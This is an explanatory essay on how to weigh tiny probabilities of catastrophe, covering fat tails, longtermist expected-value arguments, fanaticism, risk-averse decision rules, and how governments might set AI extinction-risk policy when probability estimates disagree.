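The chance people should give to an extreme event depends on how well they know the spread of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes follow a bell curve whose width is known. An outcome six standard deviations below the average then has about a one-in-a-billion chance. But if people have to estimate the width from ten past observations, the true width might be larger than their estimate, and they should give such an outcome about a 1 in 15,000 chance. Statisticians say that the second distribution has a "fat tail", because its probabilities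 fall slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

The next step is to weight those outcomes by how much they would hurt. If σ is 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra pound four times as valuable. With a thin tail, each further halving soon becomes much less than a quarter as likely as the one before, so very bad outcomes add less and less to the total. With a fat tail, the probabilities fall more and more slowly, until each further halving is more than a quarter as likely as the one before. Each worse outcome then adds more to the total than the last, and the total has no limit.

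People who took this literally would give up almost everything they had to guarantee one more pound in the future. More evidence lowers the probability we should assign to the worst outcomes, but no finite amount of evidence removes the problem.

Weitzman made the total finite by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some minimum, which he linked to the value of a statistical life. If society's survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption and σ is 2, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra pound at that level is worth about 10,000 times as much as it is today. If survival is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, the minimum is about 0.1%, and an extra pound is worth about a million times as much. The total can therefore depend heavily on the value of society's survival, which nobody knows.

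### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought the theorem relied on very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If losing all consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even if the probability of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus suggests treating the loss as extremely bad but finite.

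A fat tail is also not enough by itself to make the expected loss infinite. In Nordhaus's simplified version, k measures how quickly very low levels of consumption become unlikely, and the expected loss is finite whenever k + 2 is greater than σ. For example, it is finite if k is 1.5 and σ is 2.5, but infinite if k is 1 and σ is 3.5. Nordhaus looked at past collapses in consumption and found that their tail did not seem fat enough to make the expected loss infinite. This is only modest reassurance about extinction, because no past collapse killed everyone.

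Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem leaves out policies. Even if the expected loss is infinite, people cannot decide what to do without knowing how much each option would change it. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect how much people spend on asteroid defence. People also cannot spend without limit on every deeply uncertain danger. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* reports that Nordhaus listed many others, including strangelets, runaway computer systems and alien invaders.

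The two economists agreed more than this exchange suggests. Nordhaus accepted that extreme events are sometimes very important, although he saw "no loaded gun" in climate change. Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

If only people alive today count, the loss from extinction is capped at the value of their lives. Counting future generations would raise that cap. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, though the total would be lower with the smaller values that poorer countries use. At $80 quadrillion, it would be worth paying Nordhaus's $10 trillion to stop an asteroid that would kill everyone only if the chance of an impact were above 1 in 8,000.

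## What happens to expected value when all future people count?

Many philosophers think that future people matter as much as people alive today. On this view, extinction would be far worse than eight billion deaths, because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Even a tiny reduction in the risk could then be worth more than almost anything else people do. Critics doubt that the expected future is long enough to support this conclusion. They also doubt that anyone should trust expected value when it combines tiny probabilities with enormous payoffs.

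### The argument from astronomical stakes

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the best thing people can do today is usually whatever most benefits the far future. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper gives a cautious calculation. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion lives in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that future would contain 10¹⁷ lives. A 0.1% chance of that many lives is 10¹⁴ lives in expectation.

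Suppose a project lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. Its expected benefit is 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶, or a million lives. Mosquito nets save a life from malaria for about $5,000, so saving a million people that way would cost $5 billion. If the project cost less than that, it would be the better way to spend the money.

Greaves and MacAskill think the true expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴, because people might settle other planets or create digital minds. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) uses a conservative figure of 10¹⁶ lives, which makes the same tiny reduction worth 100 million lives. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) quotes a passage in which Bostrom also considers a civilisation spread across the stars, with room for 10⁵² digital lives. If that figure has even a 1% chance of being right,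 lowering the risk by 10⁻²⁰ is worth 10³⁰ lives.

Some philosophers reject the argument because they see nothing good in creating extra happy people. The objections below apply even if future lives count in full.

### Thorstad's model

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model by Toby Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and each brings the same probability of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries in a row is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

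v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which add up to v/r. The project is therefore worth

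fr × v/r = fv

and r has disappeared. The table shows this for a 10% cut.

| Risk in every century | Rise in the chance of surviving this one | Worth of surviving it | Worth of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 50v | 0.1v |
| 0.2% | 0.02 points | 500v | 0.1v |

When the risk is high, a 10% cut saves humanity more often, but humanity then has less time left.

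A tenth of a century's value is still large, about a billion lives if each century has ten billion. But even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only v, and cutting the risk by a trillionth of its current level would be worth a hundredth of one life.

In the same model, raising the chance of surviving this century by 10⁻⁸ is worth a million lives only if r is about 1 in 10,000. If r is 20%, the expected value of surviving this century is five centuries, or 50 billion lives, so the same increase is worth 500 lives. Anyone who accepts Ord's estimate of a one in six risk for this century and also expects 10¹⁴ future lives must think the risk will fall.

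Thorstad tried other assumptions that might restore the large expected values. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth 10v and the hundredth 100v, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.5v when r is 20%. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5v. If every century is instead worth v, a project that cuts the risk by 10% in all of them is worth about 0.56v. All three results would be much larger if r were low.

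### Why the risk has to fall

Carl Sagan, the astronomer, thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent powerful technology and before they learn to control it. To model this, Thorstad assumes that the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level, s, forever. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

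The first part is never more than fv. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by what that period is worth. With r at 20%, a 10% cut is worth:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. They should do a lot to survive if the danger lasts for a weekend. But if it lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

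Thorstad concludes that pessimism about extinction usually weakens the case for preventing it. Pessimism about every century does weaken it, but people who warn that the danger is high now strengthen their case if they can also argue that it will soon pass. For example, with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the 10% cut is worth 16v if the present risk is 20% and only about 2v if it is 2%.

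Thorstad doubts that the risk of extinction can fall as far as the pessimist needs. New technology created the danger, and people will keep inventing more. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they give few details. The leaders of a world government, for example, would be responsible for at most about twenty times as many people as a large country's government is now, so they might care twenty times as much about extinction. But the pessimist needs the risk to fall by a much larger factor. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 this century. A hostile AI or an engineered disease could probably reach Mars too.

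*High risk, low reward* leaves out the argument that advanced AI could itself end the time of perils by managing every other risk, because that argument would take too long to assess. For people who think AI is the main danger, it is probably the most important argument.

### The three mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, looks for the same kind of problem in published estimates.

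Bostrom's calculation treats a 10⁻⁸ reduction in extinction risk as small. But humanity would need a risk below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years. Thorstad objects that the calculation confuses the total risk over all time, which people today can hardly control, with the risk in their own century, which they might be able to control. To keep the total risk low, each generation would have to make sacrifices for later ones and trust them to do the same.

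The next mistake is to consider one danger and ignore the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and one of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. If other dangers keep the total risk at 20% a century, preventing a biological catastrophe gains only five centuries on average instead of 10,000, so each year of life saved costs 2,000 times as much, or about $35,000 to $100,000. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so the programme might still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But it would no longer be as cost-effective as the best health charities, which save a year of life for about $100.

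The last mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Birth rates are below replacement in most rich countries and falling elsewhere. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing wipes out humanity. Cutting the risk by 10⁻⁸ would then save 200 to 300 future lives instead of a million. Thorstad admits that forecasts so far ahead could easily be wrong.

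These are disputable assumptions about the future, not mistakes in arithmetic. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), disputes them. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity can ever reduce the risk to nearly zero, and only a 10% chance that a humanity saved today would last long enough to do it. The project is then 100 times less valuable. If there is only a 1% chance that people will spread as widely as they can, its value falls by another factor of 100. Together, these discounts divide 10⁵² by 10,000, which still leaves 10⁴⁸.

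This reply is right about how expected value works, because someone can be almost certain that Thorstad's simple model is correct and still get most of the expected value from the possibility that it isn't. Suppose they are 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, and think there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 1 in 10 million after two centuries. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v in the first case and about 160,000v in the second, so the cut's expected value is about 1,600v. Even if they gave the second case only one chance in a million, it would contribute more than the first.

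But the argument originally relied only on the claims that extinction is a serious danger and that preventing it would save a vast future. It now also requires that humanity might eliminate nearly all risk and might then become enormous. One commenter on the post thought these extra assumptions would put off many people, including donors. The less likely the assumptions are, the more the conclusion depends on multiplying very small probabilities by very large numbers.

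### Pascal's mugging

In a short dialogue from 2009, Bostrom imagines a mugger who stops the philosopher Blaise Pascal but has forgotten to bring a weapon. The mugger instead offers to use magic powers to give Pascal a huge number of extra happy days in exchange for his wallet. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that the mugger will deliver, and would part with his wallet for ten happy days. If the mugger promises 10¹⁸ days, the offer is worth 1,000 days in expectation, so Pascal should hand over the wallet. If Pascal becomes more sceptical, the mugger can make up for it by promising more days.

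This reasoning relies on a principle that philosophers call fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it roughly as the claim that, for any probability above zero and any finite good, there is some larger finite good such that having that probability of getting the larger good is better than getting the smaller one for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks there is no limit to how good an outcome can be has to accept this. On this view, a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of saving more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives is better than saving one life for certain.

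Pascal might answer that the mugger's promise becomes less believable as it grows. If his credence fell at least as fast as the prize grew, a larger promise would not help the mugger. A comment on the reply to Thorstad applies similar reasoning to the far future, on the grounds that in everyday life the expected payoff often falls as the advertised reward rises. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this answer rarely works, because anyone who gives even a small credence to the prize growing faster than the probability shrinks still faces the problem that a large enough promise can outweigh its improbability.

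### Why fanaticism is hard to reject

Wilkinson doesn't think the fact that most people find fanaticism absurd is enough to reject it, because people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's argument for fanaticism starts with a story about the devil. Someone with one year to live can trade it for a 0.999 probability of ten happy years, but will otherwise die at once. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², 1,000 with 0.999³, and so on. Each offer multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the probability by only a thousandth of its value, so each seems better than the last. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving.

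To avoid this, they have to say either that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slightly lower probability, or that a series of improvements can end in something no better than where it began.

Wilkinson's main argument uses a different pair of principles. Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, sets out a version with a distant planet, Kepler-186f. Suppose that you can create either one happy life on Earth for certain, or 101 happy lives with a probability of 1%. Nothing you do affects Kepler-186f, where there is a 1% chance of no happy lives and a 0.99% chance of each number from 1 to 100. Suppose also that your risky option succeeds in exactly the case where the distant planet has none. These are the chances for the two planets together:

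| Total happy lives | If you choose the certain life | If you choose the 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

The only difference is that the risky choice moves a 0.01% chance from the worst total to the best one. So it is better for the two planets together by stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some.

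But you can't affect the other planet, so it seems irrelevant to what you should do on Earth. If it is irrelevant, the 1% chance of 101 lives is also better than the certain life on Earth alone. The same argument works for a chance of one in a million, or one in 10¹⁰⁰, if the prize is large enough. Someone who rejects fanaticism has to give up stochastic dominance or admit that their choice can depend on places they cannot affect. Wilkinson adds that their choice could also depend on the past, so they might need to study ancient Egypt before giving to charity.

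These principles are open to doubt. Kosonen describes a game in which someone tosses a coin until it comes up heads, and creates 2 happy lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected number of lives is infinite, so a fanatic prefers a ticket for this game to any finite number of lives. Suppose they hold a ticket for a slightly better game, which always creates one extra life. Whatever the result, they will be willing to give it up, along with $100, for a ticket to the ordinary game. Since they can foresee this, they would pay $50 beforehand to remove the temptation, even though they could have kept the better ticket for free.

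Kosonen also shows that, in games with infinitely many possible outcomes, stochastic dominance conflicts with the principle that unaffected places are irrelevant. Limiting the principle to places whose luck is independent of one's own avoids the conflict but still leads to fanaticism. People disagree about whether puzzles about infinite games should change anyone's mind about finite choices.

### Ways out and what they cost

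The simplest response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith have defended versions of this idea, and it solves the mugger problem. But the rule needs a threshold. Suppose everyone ignores chances below one in a million. If a million donors could each lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million, they would all keep their money, even though together they could have lowered it by one percentage point. The rule's results also depend on how people describe the possible outcomes. In a lottery with ten million tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is small enough to ignore, but one of them will win.

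A person can instead put a limit on how valuable any outcome can be. Suppose the value of extra lives levels off, so that no future is worth more than 100 billion lives are worth today. Reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ is then worth at most 1,000 lives, whether the future would have held 10¹⁴ people or 10⁵². In a world already close to the limit, though, it would hardly matter whether another trillion people lived happily. The value of saving someone on Earth would also depend on how many happy people live elsewhere or lived long ago. A low limit makes people indifferent to huge differences between futures, but a very high one does little to prevent fanaticism.

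Tarsney prefers a compromise on which rationality neither requires nor forbids fanaticism. A person choosing between a certain good and a tiny chance of a far greater one may have no definite preference. This avoids the worst conclusions on both sides, but leaves a donor without an answer.

### When caution favours extinction

Expected value gives no extra weight to bad outcomes beyond their probability and size. Many people are more cautious than that. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit one reserve and be sure of seeing 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50, but it seems reasonable to choose the first.

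The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule that allows for this. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and R describes the person's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If R(p) = p^1.5, the person is moderately cautious. For Sheila, R(0.5) is about 0.35, so she would value the risky reserve at about 35 species.

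Pettigrew applies this rule to the future of humanity. He gives a long and wonderful future a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a value of 10¹⁹, measured in years of extremely happy life. A long and miserable future, perhaps with most people enslaved, has a probability of 1 in 10 million and a value of −10¹⁹. The remaining possibilities, early extinction and a mediocre future, are worth so little by comparison that they can be treated as zero here. The contributions of the two extreme futures, in trillions of happy years, are then:

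| | Ordinary expected value | Cautious rule, R(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderful future | +100 | +0.3 |
| Miserable future | −1 | −1.5 |
| Total | +99 | −1.2 |

Under the cautious rule, the wonderful future counts for about 300 times less, because p^1.5 is much smaller than p when p is small. The miserable future counts for one and a half times as much. Making extinction more likely reduces the chances of both in the same proportion, which is a terrible loss in expected value but a slight improvement under the cautious rule.

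Pettigrew also argues that even people who enjoy risk should use a cautious rule when others could be harmed. If a climber is roped to seven others and three of them would rather turn back than risk a serious fall, the climber should probably turn back.

The result holds for any probability of extinction, but it fails for R(p) = p^1.5 if art, science and other achievements make the wonderful future more than about two and a half times as valuable. It can also fail if the money spent on preventing extinction also improves the quality of the future. A cautious person has reason to spend it that way, because it can make a miserable future less likely without anyone having to die.

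Pettigrew expects many readers to treat the result as a reason to reject the longtermists' view of what is valuable, or the assumption that morality is only about producing the best outcomes. He remains neutral about which lesson to draw, and he does not conclude that people should try to end humanity. Someone could also reject Buchak's rule, at least for moral choices. The example shows that giving extra weight to the worst case doesn't automatically favour preventing extinction, because extinction may not be the worst case. This kind of caution also doesn't avoid fanaticism, because with R(p) = p^1.5 and no limit on value, a large enough prize still makes up for any tiny probability of winning it.

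### Small risks and small effects

A 1% risk of extinction is high enough to be worth reducing, even for someone who rejects fanaticism about tiny probabilities. People buy insurance against smaller risks, and a government that could halve this one would have a 1 in 200 chance of saving everyone.

One donor's effect may be tiny, but Tarsney points out that a small change in a probability is different from a small probability. Suppose a donation raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 80.000001%. Neither survival nor extinction is a remote possibility, so a rule that ignores remote possibilities gives no reason to ignore the donation. Similarly, a single vote almost never decides an election, but the voter's candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning with or without it. Tarsney argues that people should care about how things turn out rather than whether they personally made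 the difference. He shows that limiting the value of outcomes and ignoring remote ones can both leave people as willing as before to pay for such small changes.

A donor can also think of a small effect as a share of a larger one. Suppose a $1 billion programme would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%. On average, each $1,000 lowers the risk by 5 in a billion, which saves an expected 40 lives even if only the eight billion people alive today count. If the whole programme is worth funding, then a typical $1,000 share of it is too.

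The worry about fanaticism is much more serious when nobody has good evidence that a project lowers the risk at all. A supporter might guess that it has a one in 10²⁰ chance of saving humanity. That chance is worth less than a ten-billionth of a life if only people alive today count, but 10³² lives if 10⁵² possible future lives count too, which is more than malaria nets could ever save. The same is true of almost any other project for which someone can imagine a one in 10²⁰ chance of success.

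## How should one decide when no probability is agreed?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance of this within the next decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argued that the number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, worried that the public would take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Such estimates are popularly called P(doom). The economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocked them as made-up numbers that save people from thinking through a complicated question.

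Governments have to choose their AI policies while this argument goes on.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) gave the objection in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They begin by arguing that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast has to explain the forecast, unlike someone who quotes odds on a horse. This is especially so if some people lose far more than others. Restrictions on open AI models, for example, would hurt the companies that rely on them.

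One way to justify a probability is to point to similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Car insurers do this with the accident records of similar drivers. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

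A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are. Physicists can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests everywhere. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

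That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one could tell from a realistic record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Only one event in 100 has a true probability below 1%, and even on those events the two forecasters' scores hardly differ. Their average scores differ by roughly 0.01² under the logarithmic rule and 0.01³ under the Brier rule, which is tiny compared with how much each score varies by luck. The number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows with the inverse square of the difference, so it would take about 100 million forecasts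 under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule.

This depends on testing people mostly with ordinary events. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events that each have a one-in-a-million chance of happening. If 1% were right, there would be less than a 1% chance that none of them happened, so 500 questions would probably expose the exaggeration. The lack of similar cases is a more serious problem, because doing well on such a test, as with Karger's suggested questions about lightning, would not show that someone understands AI.

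Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because the subject attracts worried people and partly because a high estimate shows commitment to the cause in some circles. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think those who want to restrict freedom have to prove their case. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

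Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject policies such as restricting AI development, and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers asked why governments shouldn't also check that their policies would be good if the risk were high.

### Assumptions without numbers

Supporters of forecasting reply that a government's policy implies some estimate of how likely the danger is, even if the government refuses to name a probability. Calling the danger "negligible" is also a claim about probability, and a vague one, since one reader may take it to mean one in a thousand and another may take it to mean one in a billion. Somebody who says that restricting AI would increase the danger is also making a forecast, and it is fair to ask how large an increase they expect.

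A number also lets people see opinions change as evidence arrives. In mid-December 2021, users of Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. The figure was 45% by late January and reached 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. That month, commentators were still publishing flat denials that Russia would invade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for events like this, because there have been other invasions, so the example doesn't answer their objection about AI.

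In 2025 the two extended their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Even with a reliable probability, they wrote, nobody could finish the calculation, because it is unclear whether some policies would raise or lower the risk. They argued that governments should instead favour policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They described some of these as "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government.

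Narayanan and Kapoor also recommended, more cautiously, promoting competition between AI companies and the release of open models. They admitted that these measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Anyone who recommends them anyway must think such an AI is unlikely, or at least far enough off that governments will have time to change course. Supporters of numerical forecasts complain about hidden assumptions of this kind, though Narayanan and Kapoor say openly that they expect AI to develop like earlier technologies.

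### Which average to use

A government that does want a number will usually find several estimates, and the result can depend heavily on how it averages them. Suppose five experts put the probability of extinction at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The median is 1% and the ordinary mean is 7.2%. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is 0.7%, about a tenth of the ordinary mean.

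For an expected-value calculation, the mean is the right choice if each expert is equally likely to be right. If the shares of red balls in five bags match the five estimates, a ball drawn from a randomly chosen bag has a 7.2% chance of being red. Anyone who used the geometric mean would accept 1p for a ticket that pays £1 if the ball is red, and would lose about 6p on average. The geometric mean also gives probabilities that don't add up to 100%, because it puts the chance of *not* drawing red at 92%. Some forecasters therefore take the geometric mean of the odds instead, which fixes the total but still gives only 0.7% for red.

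A single high estimate can dominate the mean. The expert who said 30% contributes six of the mean's 7.2 percentage points, and without that estimate the mean would be 1.5%. The geometric mean is vulnerable to very low estimates instead. If the most optimistic expert had said one in a billion rather than one in 10,000, the geometric mean would have fallen by a factor of ten, while the mean would hardly have changed.

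The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts all have the same evidence and each misjudges it by some random factor. An extreme answer is then probably a mistake, and multiplying the answers together tends to cancel the mistakes. But the disagreement about AI seems to come largely from different views of how the world works. If any of those views might be correct, they are more like the five bags, and the arithmetic mean is better. It should be weighted if some views are more believable than others.

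Narayanan and Kapoor notice a related effect in how forecasts are scored. A forecaster torn equally between the five figures gets the best expected score by reporting their average, 7.2%, although four of the five are lower. Narayanan and Kapoor think the median might be closer to what people mean by a "true belief". That may be so, but a government needs the 7.2% to calculate expected value.

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* shows how much the choice of average can matter when a risk has several stages. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of six stages much like Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody builds human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, drawing the answer for each stage from a randomly chosen respondent. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, and about half of them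 were below 3%.

The results are mostly low because a low answer at one stage reduces the product more than a high answer at another can raise it. Six stages at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% lowers the product to 0.8%, and then changing another to 100% raises it only to 1.3%.

Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that "means are misleading". Even if the risk is probably low, 1.6% may not be the right number for a funder to use. In about 5% of the simulations, the risk was 50% or more. If every simulation is equally likely to describe the world, those simulations alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

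Taking the estimate for each stage from a different person also assumes that the stages are unrelated. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a candidate who gets through the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so the later ones are easier. The stages in Carlsmith's model are linked in a similar way.

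If the risk is either very low or very high, Bates advises spending more to find out which, for example by studying how hard it would be to contain an AI system that misbehaved. This advice holds whichever average one prefers.

### Deciding with a range

People who would rather not average can use an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities that the evidence does not narrow to one number. They then need a different decision rule, because each option has a range of expected values.

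Suppose a government thinks the chance that AI will kill everyone is between 0.01% and 5%, and won't be more exact. It values the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each and, for simplicity, counts nothing else. It is considering two policies, with invented costs and effects. An inspection scheme costs $2 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk. A law that slows AI development costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth.

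| Policy | Net benefit if the risk is 0.01% | Net benefit if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection scheme | $1.4 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| Slowdown law | −$966 billion | $16 trillion |

A cautious government could judge each policy by its worst expected result anywhere in the range. For all three policies, that result comes at 5%, where extinction is most likely. The expected loss there, including the policy's cost and the remaining risk, is $170 trillion for doing nothing, $168 trillion for the inspections and $154 trillion for the law. By this rule, the government should pass the law, just as it would if it were certain that the risk was 5%.

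Under this rule, whoever sets the top of the range has great power over the decision. If the top were 0.3% instead of 5%, the rule would favour the inspections. The law can also be the worst choice under this rule if its effects are uncertain. Suppose the law might *raise* the risk by a tenth, because research would move to less careful countries. Its worst expected loss would then be $188 trillion, the highest of the three options.

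A more permissive rule rejects a policy only if some other policy is better at every probability in the range. The government can then rule out doing nothing without agreeing on a probability, because the inspections are worth more than they cost even at 0.01%. But the rule cannot choose between the inspections and the law, because the law is better when the risk is above 0.33% and the inspections are better when it is below. If the range started at 0.001%, the rule would no longer reject doing nothing, because at the bottom of the range the inspections would be worth only $340 million, less than they cost.

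A government that follows the permissive rule could also waste a lot of money. It might pass the law, pay half the cost, and then repeal the law before it had any effect. The rule allows both decisions, even though never passing the law would have been better whatever the risk was.

### Finding where the decision flips

Break-even analysis starts from the decision and asks what the probability would have to be to change it. If a policy costs C and removes a fraction f of a risk whose full loss would be L, it is worth having when the risk is above

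C / (f × L)

For the slowdown law, this threshold is $1 trillion divided by a tenth of $3,400 trillion, or 0.29%. It rises to the 0.33% given earlier if the alternative is the inspection scheme instead of nothing. The government now needs to know only whether the risk is above 0.33%, not whether it is 1% or 5%.

People who disagree about the risk may still agree on whether to pass the law. The 2022 tournament's median estimates for extinction caused by AI were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Both are above the break-even point of 0.33%, so this imaginary law would be worthwhile at either estimate. If it removed only a twentieth of the risk, the break-even point would rise to 0.73%, and the law would be worthwhile only at the experts' median. The debate may then have to shift from the probability of extinction to how well the law works, which is often easier to study.

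Even a very poor estimate can show whether a policy is worthwhile if it is far enough from the break-even point. titotal describes a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks in which deadlier attacks become rarer along a nearly straight line on a suitable graph. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. titotal warns readers not to take this figure seriously, since a slight bend in the line could change it a thousandfold. But even a risk a thousand times higher would be only 3 in a million, so a policy with a break-even point of 0.33% would still not be worthwhile. This reasoning fails if new weapons have made past attacks a useless guide, which is the main worry.

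The decision has to depend on whether the risk is *probably* above the break-even point, not on whether anyone can be sure it is below. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ignorance of a subject is no reason to give a strange event a probability of at least a few percent.

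The probability compared with the break-even point also has to be the risk without the policy. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor gives the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The probability of extinction is then almost zero, but cancelling the deflection mission for that reason would be a bad mistake. The risk without the policy is easy to define for an asteroid but difficult to define for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them.

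Forecasters can avoid some of this disagreement by estimating the risk twice, once assuming a government adopts a policy and once assuming it does not. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* recommends such conditional forecasts because people can use them without first agreeing on the overall level of risk. Two forecasters might put the risk at 10% and 0.1% but both expect a policy to halve it. They would still disagree about how many lives the policy would save, so conditional forecasts are most useful for choosing between policies that cost about the same.

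In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to join the advisory panel of a new institute. He had been asked by Jacob Tsimerman, who gave up mathematical research for AI safety after winning a Fields Medal. Gowers agreed because he did not know how worried to be and the stakes were so high, rather than because he shared Tsimerman's level of concern. He wrote that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, that would save more than eight million lives on average.

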